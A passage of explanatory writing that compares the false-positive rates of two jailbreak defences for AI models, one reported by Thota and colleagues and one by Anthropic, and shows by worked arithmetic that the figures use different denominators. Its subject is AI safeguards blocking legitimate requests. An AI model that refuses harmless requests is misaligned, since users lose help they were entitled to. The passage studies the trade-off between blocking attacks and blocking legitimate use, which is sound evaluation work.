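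The false positive figures use different denominators. Thota and colleagues blocked 6.2% of harmless requests chosen because they sound dangerous, and Anthropic's system refused 0.05% of everything. Suppose that 0.5% of ordinary requests touch on a subject that a defence covers, that all of these are legitimate, and that the defence never blocks anything else. If it blocked 10% of them, its overall refusal rate would be

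0.005 × 0.10 = 0.05%.

If 0.5% of requests were sensitive, a defence that blocked 6.2% of those and no others would have an overall false-alarm rate of 0.031%. Anthropic's lower figure could therefore reflect more false alarms on sensitive requests than Thota and colleagues reported, or far fewer.

A fair comparison would test both defences on the same model, with the same attackers and the same harmless traffic. Only a company that runs its own model could do the full comparison, because the probe needs the model's activations.
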